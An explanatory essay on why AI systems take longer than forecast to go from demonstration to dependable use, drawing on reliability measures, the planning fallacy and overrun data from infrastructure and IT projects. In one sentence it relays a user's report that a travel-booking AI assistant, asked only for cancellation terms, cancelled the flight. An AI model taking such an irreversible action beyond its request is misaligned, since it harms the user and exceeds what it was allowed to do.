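# Why AI systems take longer than forecast to go from impressive demonstration to dependable use

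## What separates a convincing demonstration from a dependable AI system?

The last stretch of an AI system's development runs from its first convincing demonstration to its dependable use, and it can take years. To see why, suppose a company builds an assistant that books travel. A customer types a request in ordinary language, and the assistant finds the flights, enters the passengers' details, pays and sends a confirmation. It gets nine in ten bookings right.

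An AI assistant that gets 90% of bookings right will impress most people who watch it work. If errors are independent, it will complete five bookings in a row on stage 59% of the time, and more often if the presenter can rehearse and choose the requests. But the audience learns less from those five successes than it may think. An assistant that failed only once in 10,000 bookings would almost always complete all five, so it is less than twice as likely to do so as the 90% assistant.

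If the same assistant handles 10,000 bookings a day, it makes 1,000 errors. Some are trivial, such as a window seat for a customer who wanted the aisle, but others leave a family in the wrong city. The company doesn't know in advance which bookings are wrong, so it has to check all 10,000 to catch the errors. If each check takes a clerk three minutes, that is 500 hours of work a day, or full shifts for about sixty people, which uses up much of the saving. If the company doesn't check, customers discover the errors themselves, in some cases only when they are at the airport.

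The 90% figure is invented, but products of this kind exist. Dent (2026), in *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent*, reported the launch of an agent that can book trips, concert tickets and restaurants. Two months later, easyJet (2026) connected its flights and package holidays to Muse, a personal agent from Meta, so that customers can search and compare live prices through it. Direct Message News' *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (2026) relays one user's complaint that an assistant, when asked for a flight's cancellation terms, cancelled the flight.

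### Capability, reliability and nines

Capability is what a system can do, and developers usually measure it as average success on a set of tasks. The invented assistant's 90% is a measure of capability. Reliability is how consistently and predictably a system succeeds, across repeated runs and changed conditions, and how bad its failures are. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, divide it into four parts, which they draw from the practice of aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures kill people. For the travel assistant they come to roughly this:

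- Consistency: the same request, made twice, produces the same result.
- Robustness: the assistant still works when an airline's website times out, or when the customer writes "get me to Rome" instead of "book a flight to Rome".
- Predictability: when the assistant expresses high confidence in a booking, the booking is in fact more likely to be right.
- Safety: when the assistant fails, the damage is small.

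None of these can be inferred from the average success rate. Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency by running every task several times. If the share of successful runs on a task is p, the task scores (2p − 1)², and the system's score is the mean over all tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, while one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Imagine two assistants that both get 90% of bookings right, and so would tie on a standard benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks with a score). The first handles every ordinary trip correctly but always fails on the tenth of requests that involve an infant, which gives it a consistency of 1. The second fails on a random tenth of all requests, which gives it a consistency of 0.64. The company could put the first assistant to work fairly soon by sending all infant bookings to a clerk. No such rule would work for the second, because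 its failures are random.

Engineers often count reliability in nines: 90% success is one nine, 99% is two, and 99.9% is three. A company handling 10,000 tasks a day would face 100 errors a day at two nines and one at four nines. Andrej Karpathy, who led self-driving work at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that a demo that works 90% of the time is "just the first nine", and that each further nine takes about as much work as the one before. Counting nines ignores how severe each failure is, so safety-critical industries set separate limits for their worst failures. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, a limit that does not apply to lesser failures such as late departures.

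A demonstration shows that a system can do a task at least sometimes, under conditions its makers chose or accepted. Some demonstrations prove more than others. Karpathy puts the least trust in those prepared purely for show and a little more in those visitors can try for themselves, but he considers even these well short of a product. A dependable system serves ordinary users at an agreed low failure rate, without an expert standing by to catch errors.

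The standard engineering definition, from Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues' *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, is that a system is dependable if it avoids failures more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. What is acceptable depends on the use. An assistant that drafts three possible itineraries for a customer to review may be dependable at 90%, because a bad draft wastes only a minute. The same software is far from dependable at that rate if it can use the customer's credit card. The time it takes to get from a convincing demonstration to dependable use therefore depends partly on the job, and a system can become dependable for one use years before it does for another.

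### Four dates that forecasts confuse

People who predict when AI will "do" a job may have any of four dates in mind.

1. First success is the day a system does the task once. For self-driving, Karpathy points to a truck that drove itself at Carnegie Mellon University in 1986. He also recalls a faultless ride around Palo Alto in about 2014 in a car from Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, after which he thought the technology was very close.
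2. Benchmark success is the day a system's average score on a set of test tasks passes some chosen mark. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and described the model as able to fill in online forms and update customer records. It set a record with that score, which still left more than a quarter of the marks unearned.
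3. Launch with human supervision is the day ordinary users get the system while people stand by to catch or repair its errors. Users may never see those people. Karpathy said that driverless cars rely on remote staff more than passengers might expect, so that the developers have moved the person out of sight and not removed them, though he added that he did not know the specifics of Waymo's operation.
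4. Unattended service is the day the system works for ordinary users, at the agreed failure rate, with nobody standing by. This is the date on which dependable service begins.

Someone who predicted in 2023 that AI agents would be booking trips by 2026 was right if they meant that such a product would launch, as Lola shows. A launch does not establish that anyone can safely leave the agent unwatched. A company can even release a product before the product does well on any benchmark.

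The last date is also the hardest to pin down. When Patel asked why self-driving had taken a decade, Karpathy objected that it was not finished. By self-driving he meant driverless cars so common that people no longer bother to get a licence. Someone who counts the first paid ride in a car with no driver as the finish will measure a much shorter last stretch.

Some of the delay before AI systems can work unattended has causes other than errors. On 11 November 2026 United Airlines banned AI agents from booking its flights for travellers, a ban that would cover even an agent that never made a mistake. The airline cited security risks and possible breaches of federal rules, according to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*.

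### Forecasts, targets and commitments

A date's meaning also depends on why someone gave it. It may be a forecast of what they expect to happen, a target they aim for, or a commitment they promise to meet. McConnell observes in *Demystifying the Black Art of Software Estimation* that executives who ask for an "estimate" often want a target or a commitment, and that a target can be desirable, or even mandatory, without being achievable.

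The engineers building the travel assistant forecast that it will take 15 months to reach unattended service. The chief executive sets a target of 6 months, to be ready before the summer season, and the sales staff commit to delivering it to an airline in 10. The work takes 12. The overrun ratio (actual duration divided by estimate) is 2.0 against the target, 1.2 against the commitment and 0.8 against the forecast. A newspaper could truthfully report that the project took twice as long as the chief executive wanted, although the engineers' forecast was too cautious. Missing the target shows that the chief executive wanted the work done faster than the company could do it. It is evidence of a forecasting error only if the chief executive also expected to meet the target.

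Confusion over what "estimate" means distorts statistics on overruns. *Software effort estimation terminology* (Grimstad, Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold, 2005) examined projects at one Norwegian software company whose staff had supposedly all recorded the effort they thought most likely. Some had, and their projects used 11% more effort than estimated. Others had added a buffer for risk, and their projects used 8% less. With the buffers removed, the second group's overrun was about 10%, so the two groups had estimated about equally well and differed only in what they meant by "estimate".

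A project can also meet its deadline with work left undone. One of the three researchers had worked on a project that fell two weeks behind schedule but had a fixed deadline. The team cut back testing and delivered everything on time and on budget, so the usual measures showed no schedule overrun. Similarly, an AI company that promised unattended service by June can launch in June with supervisors and say it kept its promise. Anyone who scores such promises has to check which of the four dates the company actually reached.

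### The planning fallacy and the outside view

People who forecast their own work honestly often commit the planning fallacy. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) defined this as the confident belief that one's own project will go to plan, held while knowing that the vast majority of similar projects ran late. People who make this error know the record but don't apply it to their own project.

The term "planning fallacy" comes from Kahneman and Tversky's *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), which traced the error to what later writers call the inside view, estimating from the project's own details, such as its tasks, staff and foreseeable obstacles. The error is partly arithmetical. A building opens on time only if no delivery is late, no strike occurs and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, but if ten independent mishaps each have a 10% chance of happening, the chance of at least one is 65%.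 Planners who dismiss each one as unlikely will therefore probably miss their schedule.

The outside view forecasts how long a project will take from how long similar projects took. Kahneman and Tversky ask "how long do such projects usually last?", which can be answered without a theory of what will go wrong. The completed projects used for comparison are called the reference class. In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, Flyvbjerg (2006) sets out reference class forecasting in three steps: find a class of similar past projects, establish the distribution of their outcomes, and place the new project in that distribution. The class has to be broad enough to be statistically meaningful and narrow enough for a fair comparison. He concedes that this is harder for new and unfamiliar technologies, and AI is plainly one of them.

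Kahneman and Tversky had a partial remedy, which is also the best justification for comparing AI with bridges and railways. Projects that differ too much to compare in absolute cost may be comparable in the percentage by which they exceed their budgets, since that percentage reflects how realistic planners are, and planners have more in common than their projects do. This argument is reasonable, but the planning fallacy concerns people's forecasts of their own projects. It applies when an AI company announces when its product will be ready, but it gives no reason to expect that an academic's guess about when somebody else's model will pass a mathematics test will be too early.

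### Whether AI is late at all

There is strong evidence that AI capabilities do not normally arrive late, although the travel assistant may have made delay look normal for AI. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, the newsletter Latent Space reported scores of 97.6% on the hardest versions of FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test built from unfamiliar puzzles. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the model the automated research intern he had wanted. Sceptical assessments can also become outdated quickly. In his October 2025 interview with Patel, Karpathy said that the coding agents he used still felt like elementary-school pupils. Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* quotes him saying in 2026 that things had "changed fundamentally" as of December 2025, and that he could not remember when he had last corrected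 the system. This is the testimony of one expert who could judge the code himself, so it is better evidence of capability and supervised use than of unattended service.

Patel and Karpathy disagreed about how well self-driving predicts the deployment of other AI systems. Patel argued that much of the decade spent developing self-driving went into teaching cars to perceive the world and cope with surprises, and that current models can already do a good deal of this. Bringing them into a new field may therefore be more like taking a working driverless car to a new city. Karpathy doubted that current models start with so much of this ability, but he accepted that in many jobs failure lacks the very serious consequences he blamed most for the delay in self-driving. If he is right about that, the last stretch before dependable use should be long for cars and for software that guards personal data,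 and short or absent for much else.

Safety milestones, which are dated goals for making AI understood, controllable or trustworthy, may follow a third pattern. This matters for planning alignment work (research on making AI systems act as people intend), because planners have to compare when safety and capability milestones will arrive. If both arrive later than forecast by similar amounts, the time between them stays about the same. If capability arrives early and safety late, both errors reduce that margin, and planners who adjust both forecasts by the same delay will miss the change.

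## How late and over budget do large projects run, and why?

Kahneman and Tversky noted that the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own work will take, often persists even when underestimating carries a penalty, so wishful thinking can't fully explain it. They also warned that planners who add a margin for delays usually add too little, because they start from their original estimate and don't move far enough from it. They had little systematic evidence for this beyond general experience and a study of engineers who underestimated how long power-station repairs would take, though experiments followed later.

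### Students and their theses

Buehler and colleagues asked 37 psychology students in Canada, all close to finishing their honours theses, when they would hand them in. The students' best estimates averaged 33.9 days, and their estimates for the case in which everything went as badly as possible averaged 48.6 days. They took 55.5 days on average, 1.6 times their best estimates. Fewer than a third finished by their best-estimate date, and fewer than half by their worst-case date. The averages understate the delay because they exclude four students who still had not finished when the researchers stopped keeping records two semesters later.

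The estimates were still informative, because students who predicted a later date than their classmates generally finished later (the correlation was 0.77). This makes correction possible if most estimates are too short by a similar proportion, since someone who knows the proportion can scale them up.

To check whether the students only wanted to look diligent, the researchers told some members of a second group that their predictions would be compared with their results. These students were just as optimistic as the rest. On average, the second group felt 74% certain of finishing their academic projects on time, but they finished 37% of them on time.

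Another experiment came close to testing the outside view. Students had one or two weeks to finish a computer assignment that took about an hour. A control group predicted that they would finish in 5.5 days and took 6.8. A second group first recalled when they had finished similar assignments, typically about a day before the deadline, but their predictions were as optimistic as the control group's. A third group also worked out when they would finish if they followed their usual pattern, and described how that might happen. Their predictions averaged 7.0 days, and so did their results, so they no longer guessed too early on average. But their individual predictions were no more accurate, missing by an average of 1.9 days, compared with 1.8 in the control group.

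Observers who predicted when somebody else would finish guessed too late a date. A correction based on AI developers' forecasts of their own products could therefore push an outsider's forecast in the wrong direction.

### The record of large projects

Transport projects, like student assignments, usually overrun their estimates. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared the final construction costs of 258 transport projects with the estimates decision-makers had when they approved them, adjusting for inflation. Costs exceeded the estimate in 86% of projects, and the average overrun was 28%. Rail projects ran over by 44.7% on average, bridges and tunnels by 33.8%, and roads by 20.4%. *Survival of the Un-fittest* (Flyvbjerg, 2013) adds that estimates did not improve over the 70 years the data cover, and that new railways attracted about half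 the passengers forecast.

Flyvbjerg and his collaborators have since built a database of more than 16,000 projects from 136 countries. According to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*, a review of the 2023 book by Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner, 91.5% of these projects went over budget, over schedule or both. The other 8.5% met both targets, but only about 0.5% of all the projects also delivered the promised benefits. These figures may overstate the problem, because they count a project that opens a month late the same as one that opens ten years late. The figures below are more useful because they show the size of the overruns, by type of project. They come from a 2022 version of the Oxford database that Budzier presented in *Infrastructure Project Procurement, Management, and Cost Containment*. The last column gives the share of projects with extreme costs,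 at least 88% above the estimate or at least 64% below it.

| Project type | Average cost overrun | Average schedule overrun | Extreme cost outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympic Games | 157% | 0% | 57% |
| Dams | 75% | 44% | 23% |
| Buildings | 62% | 32% | 20% |
| Rail | 39% | 32% | 10% |
| Roads | 16% | 36% | 4% |

Overruns on dams and buildings have a fat tail, which means that extreme ones are far more common than a bell curve would suggest. Planners who allow for the average overrun on a dam would still face a substantial risk of a much larger one. Cost overruns are also a poor guide to delays. Roads have the smallest cost overruns in the table but a longer average delay than railways. The Olympics open on time because the date is fixed, and the organisers spend more money to meet it.

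Other researchers find fewer overruns. For the Victorian Government's *International Major Infrastructure Projects Benchmarking Review* (2021), the Boston Consulting Group compared 379 completed projects in 14 countries with their first public commitments. Among the transport projects, 53% went over their cost estimate and about a third finished late. The average cost overrun was 28%, the same as in Flyvbjerg's 2002 sample, but the average delay was only 12%. The consultants ignored cost overruns of 5% or less and most delays of up to six months, which partly explains the lower frequencies. They also excluded 187 projects that had too little published data, and those may have gone worse than the rest. The average cost overrun therefore looks fairly solid for transport, but the "nine out of ten" figure depends heavily on which projects and overruns are counted. The evidence on delay is weaker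 than the evidence on cost.

Cost overruns vary widely by type of project. Flyvbjerg and Gardner put the average at 120% for nuclear power stations and 1% for solar power. They attribute differences like this largely to repetition. A nuclear power station is one enormous object, partly designed for its site, and it generates nothing until nearly all of it works. A solar farm consists of thousands of identical panels, so crews can improve as they install them, and finished rows can generate electricity while work continues on the others. The comparison shows that large overruns aren't inevitable in big engineering projects, but not how much of the difference comes from repetition alone, because solar farms also take less time to build and face fewer safety rules.

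### Which estimate should count?

All of these percentages depend on which estimate is used as the baseline. Suppose a parliament approves a bridge at an estimated £400 million. Engineers then work out the design in detail, and the estimate rises to £500 million by the time the builders sign the contract. The bridge finally costs £520 million. That is 30% over the estimate at approval and 4% over the estimate at contract.

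In *Debunking ‘fake news’ in a post-truth era*, Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018) attacked Flyvbjerg's work partly because it measures overruns from the decision to build. They argued that this inflates overruns, and they preferred to measure from the contract. TransportXtra's *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns* describes a dispute between "evolutionists", who hold that costs rise because a project's scope and definition change, and "psycho-strategists", who blame planners' optimism or dishonesty. Changes in scope do explain some overruns. When Los Angeles built its Blue Line light railway, it added safer crossings, better pavements and new fences, so the final bill covered a better railway than the first estimate did.

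Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018), in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, replied that the right baseline depends on the question. The contract price is right for judging whether builders keep to their bids, but Flyvbjerg had set out to measure whether politicians knew what they were approving, and for that the right baseline is the estimate at approval. The researchers also noted that Love and his co-authors, in an earlier study of 58 Australian projects, had measured from the contract price and still found overruns in 55. They accepted that changes of scope raise costs, but pointed out that planners know from experience that scope tends to grow and still leave that growth out of their estimates.

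The reply is persuasive about the choice of baseline, but Swedish data show how much that choice can matter. *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects* (Eliasson, 2024) tracks estimates for Sweden's national transport projects from early planning to completion. The estimates rose considerably during planning, while those at the final decision were close to the final cost on average. Transport Analysis (2025), a Swedish government agency, also reports that the largest increases generally come in early planning. Swedish projects would therefore seem to have almost no problem with overruns if they were measured only from the final decision.

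For AI, this means the stage at which a company announces a date matters as much as the date itself. A date announced at the first demonstration resembles an early planning estimate, so it probably needs a large correction. A date given after a year of trials with paying customers is closer to a contract price and probably needs a smaller correction.

### Optimism, deception or selection

Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl concluded that lying explains the overruns better than error does. They reasoned that honest estimates would be too high about as often as too low, and would become more accurate as forecasters gained experience. They found neither pattern in transport estimates. This rules out random error but not every honest explanation, because optimism and selection both produce errors that run mostly in one direction.

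The thesis experiments demonstrate honest optimism. Flyvbjerg grants that it fits the data on large projects better than random error does, but he doubts it is the main cause, because most of the experiments took place in simple settings and professionals who have estimated the cost of many railways should have learned to do better. He may be right, although the engineers who misjudged their power-station repairs were also professionals.

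Some forecasters and planners have also described deliberate understatement. Martin Wachs, a transport scholar, interviewed forecasters in the United States, and one admitted repeatedly raising passenger figures and cutting cost figures for a local politician who wanted a federal grant. When the project went over budget, the politician blamed the staff's forecasts. Flyvbjerg and colleagues quote another planner who said that planners often know the real costs but find it hard to tell politicians, because a high figure reduces the chance of national funding. These accounts refute the critics' claim, quoted in *Academics clash over causes of transport project cost rises* (Forster, 2018), that "no evidence at all" supports delusion and deception as the main explanations. Still, a few interviews can't establish how common the practice is, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues conceded in 2002 that they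 had not conclusively proved that lying was the main cause.

Selection alone can cause overruns, even when forecasts are honest and unbiased. Suppose a government is considering twenty tunnels, each of which would really cost £100 million. Its engineers are unbiased but imprecise, so they estimate £80 million for ten of them and £120 million for the other ten. If the government builds the ten with the lower estimates, each will run 25% over budget, although the average of all twenty estimates was exactly right. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) raise selection as an alternative to deception in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls – Deception or selection?* Kahneman and Tversky had already described the underlying statistical effect, regression to the mean, in which cases picked for an extreme first score tend to be closer to average on the second.

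The three explanations have different consequences that researchers could check:

- If planners understate costs deliberately, their private estimates should be higher than the ones they publish, and the gap should narrow when an overrun would cost them money or their jobs.
- If planners are honestly optimistic, their private and published estimates should agree, and they should underestimate even projects that will go ahead whatever the cost.
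- If selection is responsible, projects that were certain to go ahead should show no overrun on average, because nobody picked them for their low estimates.

Selection could also explain some of Flyvbjerg's evidence for deception. He reports that the projects that look best on paper run furthest over budget, and the same pattern appeared in the tunnels. He and his co-authors tentatively suggest that roads have smaller overruns than railways because American states receive most of their highway money by formula and don't have to compete for it. Without competition, planners have less reason to lie, but a low estimate is also less likely to decide which road gets built. Deception, selection and optimism probably all cause overruns, but nobody has yet measured how much each contributes.

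All three could apply to an AI company raising money. Its engineers may believe that the product will be dependable in a year. Its executives may know better but say a year anyway because a rival has promised the same. Or every company may give an honest guess, and investors may fund those with the earliest dates. An outsider who sees only the announcement usually can't tell which has happened. When Eurotunnel sold shares in the Channel Tunnel, it told investors that 10% was a reasonable allowance for unforeseen construction costs. Construction then ran 80% over budget, which any of the three could explain. Selection is the hardest to correct, since it would continue even if every company were honest. It should have less effect on an anonymous survey of researchers, where nobody wins funding by giving an early date.

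### Reference class forecasting

Reference class forecasting corrects estimates without explaining why they are too low. Suppose a city estimates that a new tram line will cost £500 million.

1. The forecaster collects completed projects that resemble the tram line. This is the step that causes most trouble for AI.
2. For each project the forecaster divides the actual cost by the estimate made at the same stage as the city's. Say there are ten tram lines, with overrun ratios of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.6, 2.1 and 3.3.
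3. The city decides how much risk of an overrun it will accept. Five of the ten lines had a ratio of 1.2 or less, so an uplift of 20% gives a budget of £600 million with a 50% chance of being enough. Eight of the ten had a ratio of 1.6 or less, so 80% confidence requires an uplift of 60% and a budget of £800 million.

Forecasters call these budgets the P50 and the P80. The same calculation works for time. If the ratios were for durations, a five-year plan would become six years at P50 and eight at P80. The average ratio in this invented class is 1.5, well above the P50 ratio, because the two worst projects raise it. A government that builds dozens of tram lines can budget each line at the average ratio, since savings on some lines will offset overruns on others. Flyvbjerg and colleagues report that clients with only one or two very large projects mostly choose the P80.

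This is a simplification, as *Planning for the planning fallacy* notes, of what Kahneman proposed. Kahneman and Tversky's original procedure also used the expert's judgement of the particular case, but only as far as such judgements had proved reliable:

corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (expert's estimate − class average)

Here ρ is the correlation between past predictions and outcomes. In their example, an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies when similar books average 4,000. If ρ is 0.6, the corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000, or 8,800 copies. Suppose the tram engineers insist that their line will come in exactly on budget, a ratio of 1.0, and that such assurances have had a correlation of only 0.2 with results. The corrected ratio is 1.5 + 0.2 × (1.0 − 1.5), or 1.4, so the engineers' assurance lowers the forecast only slightly, from 1.5 times the budget to 1.4.

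The method seems to improve forecasts. Flyvbjerg and colleagues say that a dozen independent evaluations support it. One of these, by Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016), used data from real projects and found that the method forecast both cost and time better than the other methods tested. Flyvbjerg and colleagues have a stake in the method, since they developed its practical form and apply it for clients. They also cite studies of its average accuracy, but a client who pays for a P80 budget needs to know whether about four in five such budgets turn out to be enough on projects outside the original class. Single cases can't show this. Edinburgh's planners started with a P80 forecast for their tram, and the tram cost more. Critics called this a failure of the method. Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied that one in five P80 forecasts should fail, and that the planners had in any case gone back to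 conventional estimating.

A realistic budget or deadline may also change how people work. Reason Foundation's *Examining the causes of cost overruns on rail and road projects* warns that a corrected estimate could become a new, higher baseline from which costs keep growing. Among the students with the one-hour assignment, those who had a week finished after 4.3 days on average, and those who had two weeks finished after 9.1 days. If the tram's managers know they have £800 million, they may well find ways to spend it. The city could give them £600 million and hold the other £200 million in reserve, releasing it only when they can show what went wrong.

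## Are software projects a better guide than bridges and railways?

AI products are software, so the record of software projects may be a closer guide to their delays than that of dams and railways. A team building an AI travel assistant, like other software teams, spends much of its time finding errors and getting separate parts to work together. Cost overruns also follow a different pattern in software. Most railways cost more than planned, while the typical software project costs about what was planned and a small minority cost several times as much.

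### The last tenth of the code

Programmers have long complained that the end of a project takes longer than anyone planned. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of an IBM operating system in the 1960s, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that testing is usually the part of programming that people schedule worst. How long it takes depends on how many errors there are and how subtle they are, and optimistic programmers expect few. Extra staff don't help much, because nobody can test the whole system until all its parts exist. Brooks set aside a third of his schedules for planning, half for testing and only a sixth for writing code.

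He also distrusted progress reports, observing that coding is "90% finished" for half of the total coding time. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, he advised choosing milestones that leave no room for argument, such as a version that passes every test.

Tom Cargill of Bell Labs usually gets the credit for the joke version of this complaint: the first 90% of the code takes the first 90% of the time, and the last 10% takes the other 90%. Jon Bentley popularised it in a 1985 magazine column, according to *Ninety-Ninety Rule*, an entry in a dictionary of programmers' slang. Cargill may not have invented it, since Bentley explained in *Bumper-Sticker Computer Science* that he usually credited a rule to whoever had sent it in. Taken literally, the joke gives an overrun ratio of 1.8. It is good evidence that programmers recognised the problem, but not of how often it happened.

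### The CHAOS figures

The 1994 CHAOS report by the Standish Group, a research company, put the average cost overrun of software projects at 189%. Government reports and academics repeated the number for years, but *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?*, by the Norwegian researchers Jørgensen and Moløkken, gives several reasons to doubt it.

The company never clearly defined the figure. In one place it wrote that projects overran their estimates by 189%, and in another that they cost 189% of their estimates, which is an overrun of 89%. A project with a budget of £1 million would end up costing £2.89 million by the first definition and £1.89 million by the second. The average also left out successful projects, and the company had collected its data by asking IT executives to share "failure stories". When Jørgensen and Moløkken asked how it had chosen its projects, the company replied that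 telling them would be like giving away its business for free. Three other surveys, published between 1984 and 1992, found average overruns of 33% or 34%.

The reported overrun then fell to 142% in 1996, 69% in 1998 and 43% in 2002. Jim Johnson, who founded the company, told the software news site InfoQ that the early changes in the figures had worried him too, and that he had held back the 1996 survey while his staff investigated. He attributed the changes to real shifts in the industry. Jørgensen and Moløkken suspect that the later samples contained fewer failure stories, which is more plausible than programmers halving their overruns between 1996 and 1998.

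In *The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures*, Eveleens and Verhoef (2010) applied the Standish Group's definitions of project success and failure to 5,457 forecasts from 1,211 real projects. The results bore no resemblance to how those projects had gone. They also warned that managing by these definitions corrupts estimating. For example, a company that doubled all its estimates would look very successful.

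An inflated benchmark makes bad projects look acceptable. Jørgensen and Moløkken describe a project that ran 146% over budget, which its reviewers considered not that bad because they compared it with an inflated industry average of 189%.

### Five thousand IT projects

Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, assembled a much better sample of 5,392 IT projects that finished between 2002 and 2014. They got data on about half from US government agencies through freedom of information requests, and on the rest from companies. For 4,677 projects, they had both the final cost and the estimate in the final business case, roughly the estimate at the decision to build.

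The median ratio of actual cost to budget was 1.0 and the mean was 1.8. Overruns and underruns were about equally common. Ten projects would have the same median and mean if nine cost exactly what was budgeted and the tenth cost nine times its budget. The worst actual overrun was on a small job that was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000. Tiny budgets make such ratios easier to reach, but large projects had a similar share of extreme overruns to small ones.

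A few extreme projects can also move the average a long way from one sample to the next. *Why Your IT Project Might Be Riskier Than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2013) reported a mean overrun of 27% in 1,471 projects. One in six of those overran by an average of 200%, so the rest must have averaged about 8% under budget. A later comparison by the same researchers, which Jørgensen reproduces in *How to identify risky IT projects*, gives a mean overrun of 107%. Anyone who multiplies an AI budget by the average IT overrun could therefore choose 1.3, 1.8 or 2.1, all from the same research group.

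The median is steadier, but it may make the planners' estimates look more accurate than they were. In *Overspend?*, Budzier and Flyvbjerg (2012) studied 1,355 public-sector IT projects and reported that about half of such projects had recently had their budgets cut, by 75% on average. If a government cancels three-quarters of the work and the project costs a quarter of the original estimate, the accounts show a large underrun. The 2022 study measured what projects cost but not what they delivered, so a project with a ratio of 1.0 spent the planned amount but may have delivered less software than planned.

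### The arithmetic of the tail

Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that ratios above 2 follow a power law, a fat-tailed distribution in which very large overruns become rarer only slowly. The exponent is about 2.3, which means that the density of projects at a ratio of x is proportional to x to the power −2.3. Adding up all the projects beyond x lowers the exponent by one:

share of budget-doubling projects that cost more than x times their budget = (x ÷ 2)^−1.3

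Of the projects that at least double their budget, 2^−1.3, or 41%, reach four times the budget, and 5^−1.3, or 12%, reach ten times. By the same formula, a project that has spent twice its budget and still isn't finished has an even chance of costing more than 3.4 times its budget. If it reaches four times without being finished, that figure rises to 6.8, so the likely remaining cost grows with the overrun.

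It is less clear how many projects double their budget. Flyvbjerg and colleagues count 495 projects that cost more than twice their budget and describe them as 26.5% of the observations, but 495 is only 10.6% of the 4,677 projects in the sample. The 26.5% may be a share of the projects that went over budget, in which case there were about 1,870 of those.

The mean ratio of cost to budget, 1.8, helps to check what share of projects is in the tail. Under this power law, projects in the tail cost 8.7 times their budgets on average. If they made up 26.5% of all projects, the overall mean would be at least 2.3, even if every other project cost nothing. If they made up 10.6%, the other projects would have to average about 1.0, which fits the median of 1.0. The lower share is therefore probably right for this sample. That would mean about one project in ten costs at least twice its budget, one in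 23 at least four times and one in 77 at least ten times. Other samples may be worse. A chart of a typical distribution in Jørgensen's slides shows 30% of projects costing at least twice their budgets.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues go further and conclude that IT overruns have no finite average. When they fitted the power law only to ratios above a threshold somewhere between about 7 and 19, the exponent fell below 2, which implies an infinite mean. But their formula puts only about a hundred projects above a ratio of 7, and no client can lose an infinite amount of money. Their more useful warning is that future overruns may exceed the largest one so far.

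### How one fault spreads

Most software projects go more or less to plan, but some have extreme overruns. Flyvbjerg and colleagues think this happens because the parts of a software system depend on one another. Suppose an airline replaces its booking software, and the new version stores passengers' names in a different format. The check-in desks, refund system and loyalty scheme all read those names, so programmers have to change all three, and each change may break something else. Most faults stay where they start, but a few affect a part that many others rely on, and the project becomes a disaster. The researchers compare this to lightning in a forest, where the size of the fire depends on how many trees stand close together.

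They tested the idea with a computer simulation:

1. Each simulated project has 300 components, and each component should cost one unit.
2. The program links the components at random. About half have no effect on any other, most of the rest affect between one and five, one affects 25, and one affects 75.
3. It picks one component at random and adds an overrun of between 0.1 and 280 units.
4. Every component that depends on the faulty one suffers the same overrun, and so do the components that depend on those, until the chain runs out.

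After 5,000 runs, the simulated overruns had a power-law tail with an exponent of 2.5, close to the 2.3 of the real projects. This is weaker support for the mechanism than it looks, because the simulated tail begins at 28.7 times the budget, whereas the real one begins at twice the budget. The simulation also has no projects that finish on budget, because even a fault that does not spread adds 140 units on average, or 47% of the planned cost. The simulation shows that links between components can produce a fat tail, but not that they produced the one in the real projects. The researchers acknowledge that they have not tested the mechanism on real projects. Testing it would require records of where each overrun began.

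If the explanation is right, an AI system's risk depends partly on what its makers connect it to. A travel assistant that writes to the payment, booking and refund systems gives its makers many more things to repair than one that only drafts itineraries, which can fail without breaking anything else.

### Delays are more common but less extreme

Time matters more than cost to anyone forecasting a date, but there is less evidence on it. Flyvbjerg and colleagues had schedules for only 962 projects. The delays also fitted a power law, with an exponent of 3.3. By the same arithmetic, of the projects that take at least twice as long as planned, 20% take at least four times as long and 2.5% take at least ten times as long. The corresponding figures for cost were 41% and 12%, so very long delays are much rarer than very large cost overruns. One likely reason is that the manager of a troubled project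 can hire fifty more programmers, which multiplies the cost in a month but not the time.

Ordinary delays, however, are more common than ordinary cost overruns. Budzier and Flyvbjerg report that the typical project among the 1,355 in the public sector had no cost overrun but took 24% longer than expected. The 18% that went more than 25% over budget typically cost 130% more than planned but took only 41% longer. In the comparison that Jørgensen reproduces, IT projects went over budget about half the time and railways nine times in ten, yet their average delays were similar, at 37% and 45%. Software differs from infrastructure much more in its cost overruns than in its delays.

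One software company, Landmark Graphics, did considerably worse. According to Flyvbjerg and colleagues' summary of Little (2006), *Schedule estimation and uncertainty surrounding the cone of uncertainty*, 106 projects there took twice as long as estimated on average, and the worst took nearly seven times as long. Little also found that the range of uncertainty at Landmark stayed nearly the same throughout a project. Project managers commonly assume instead that estimates become much more accurate as a project advances, an idea they call the cone of uncertainty.

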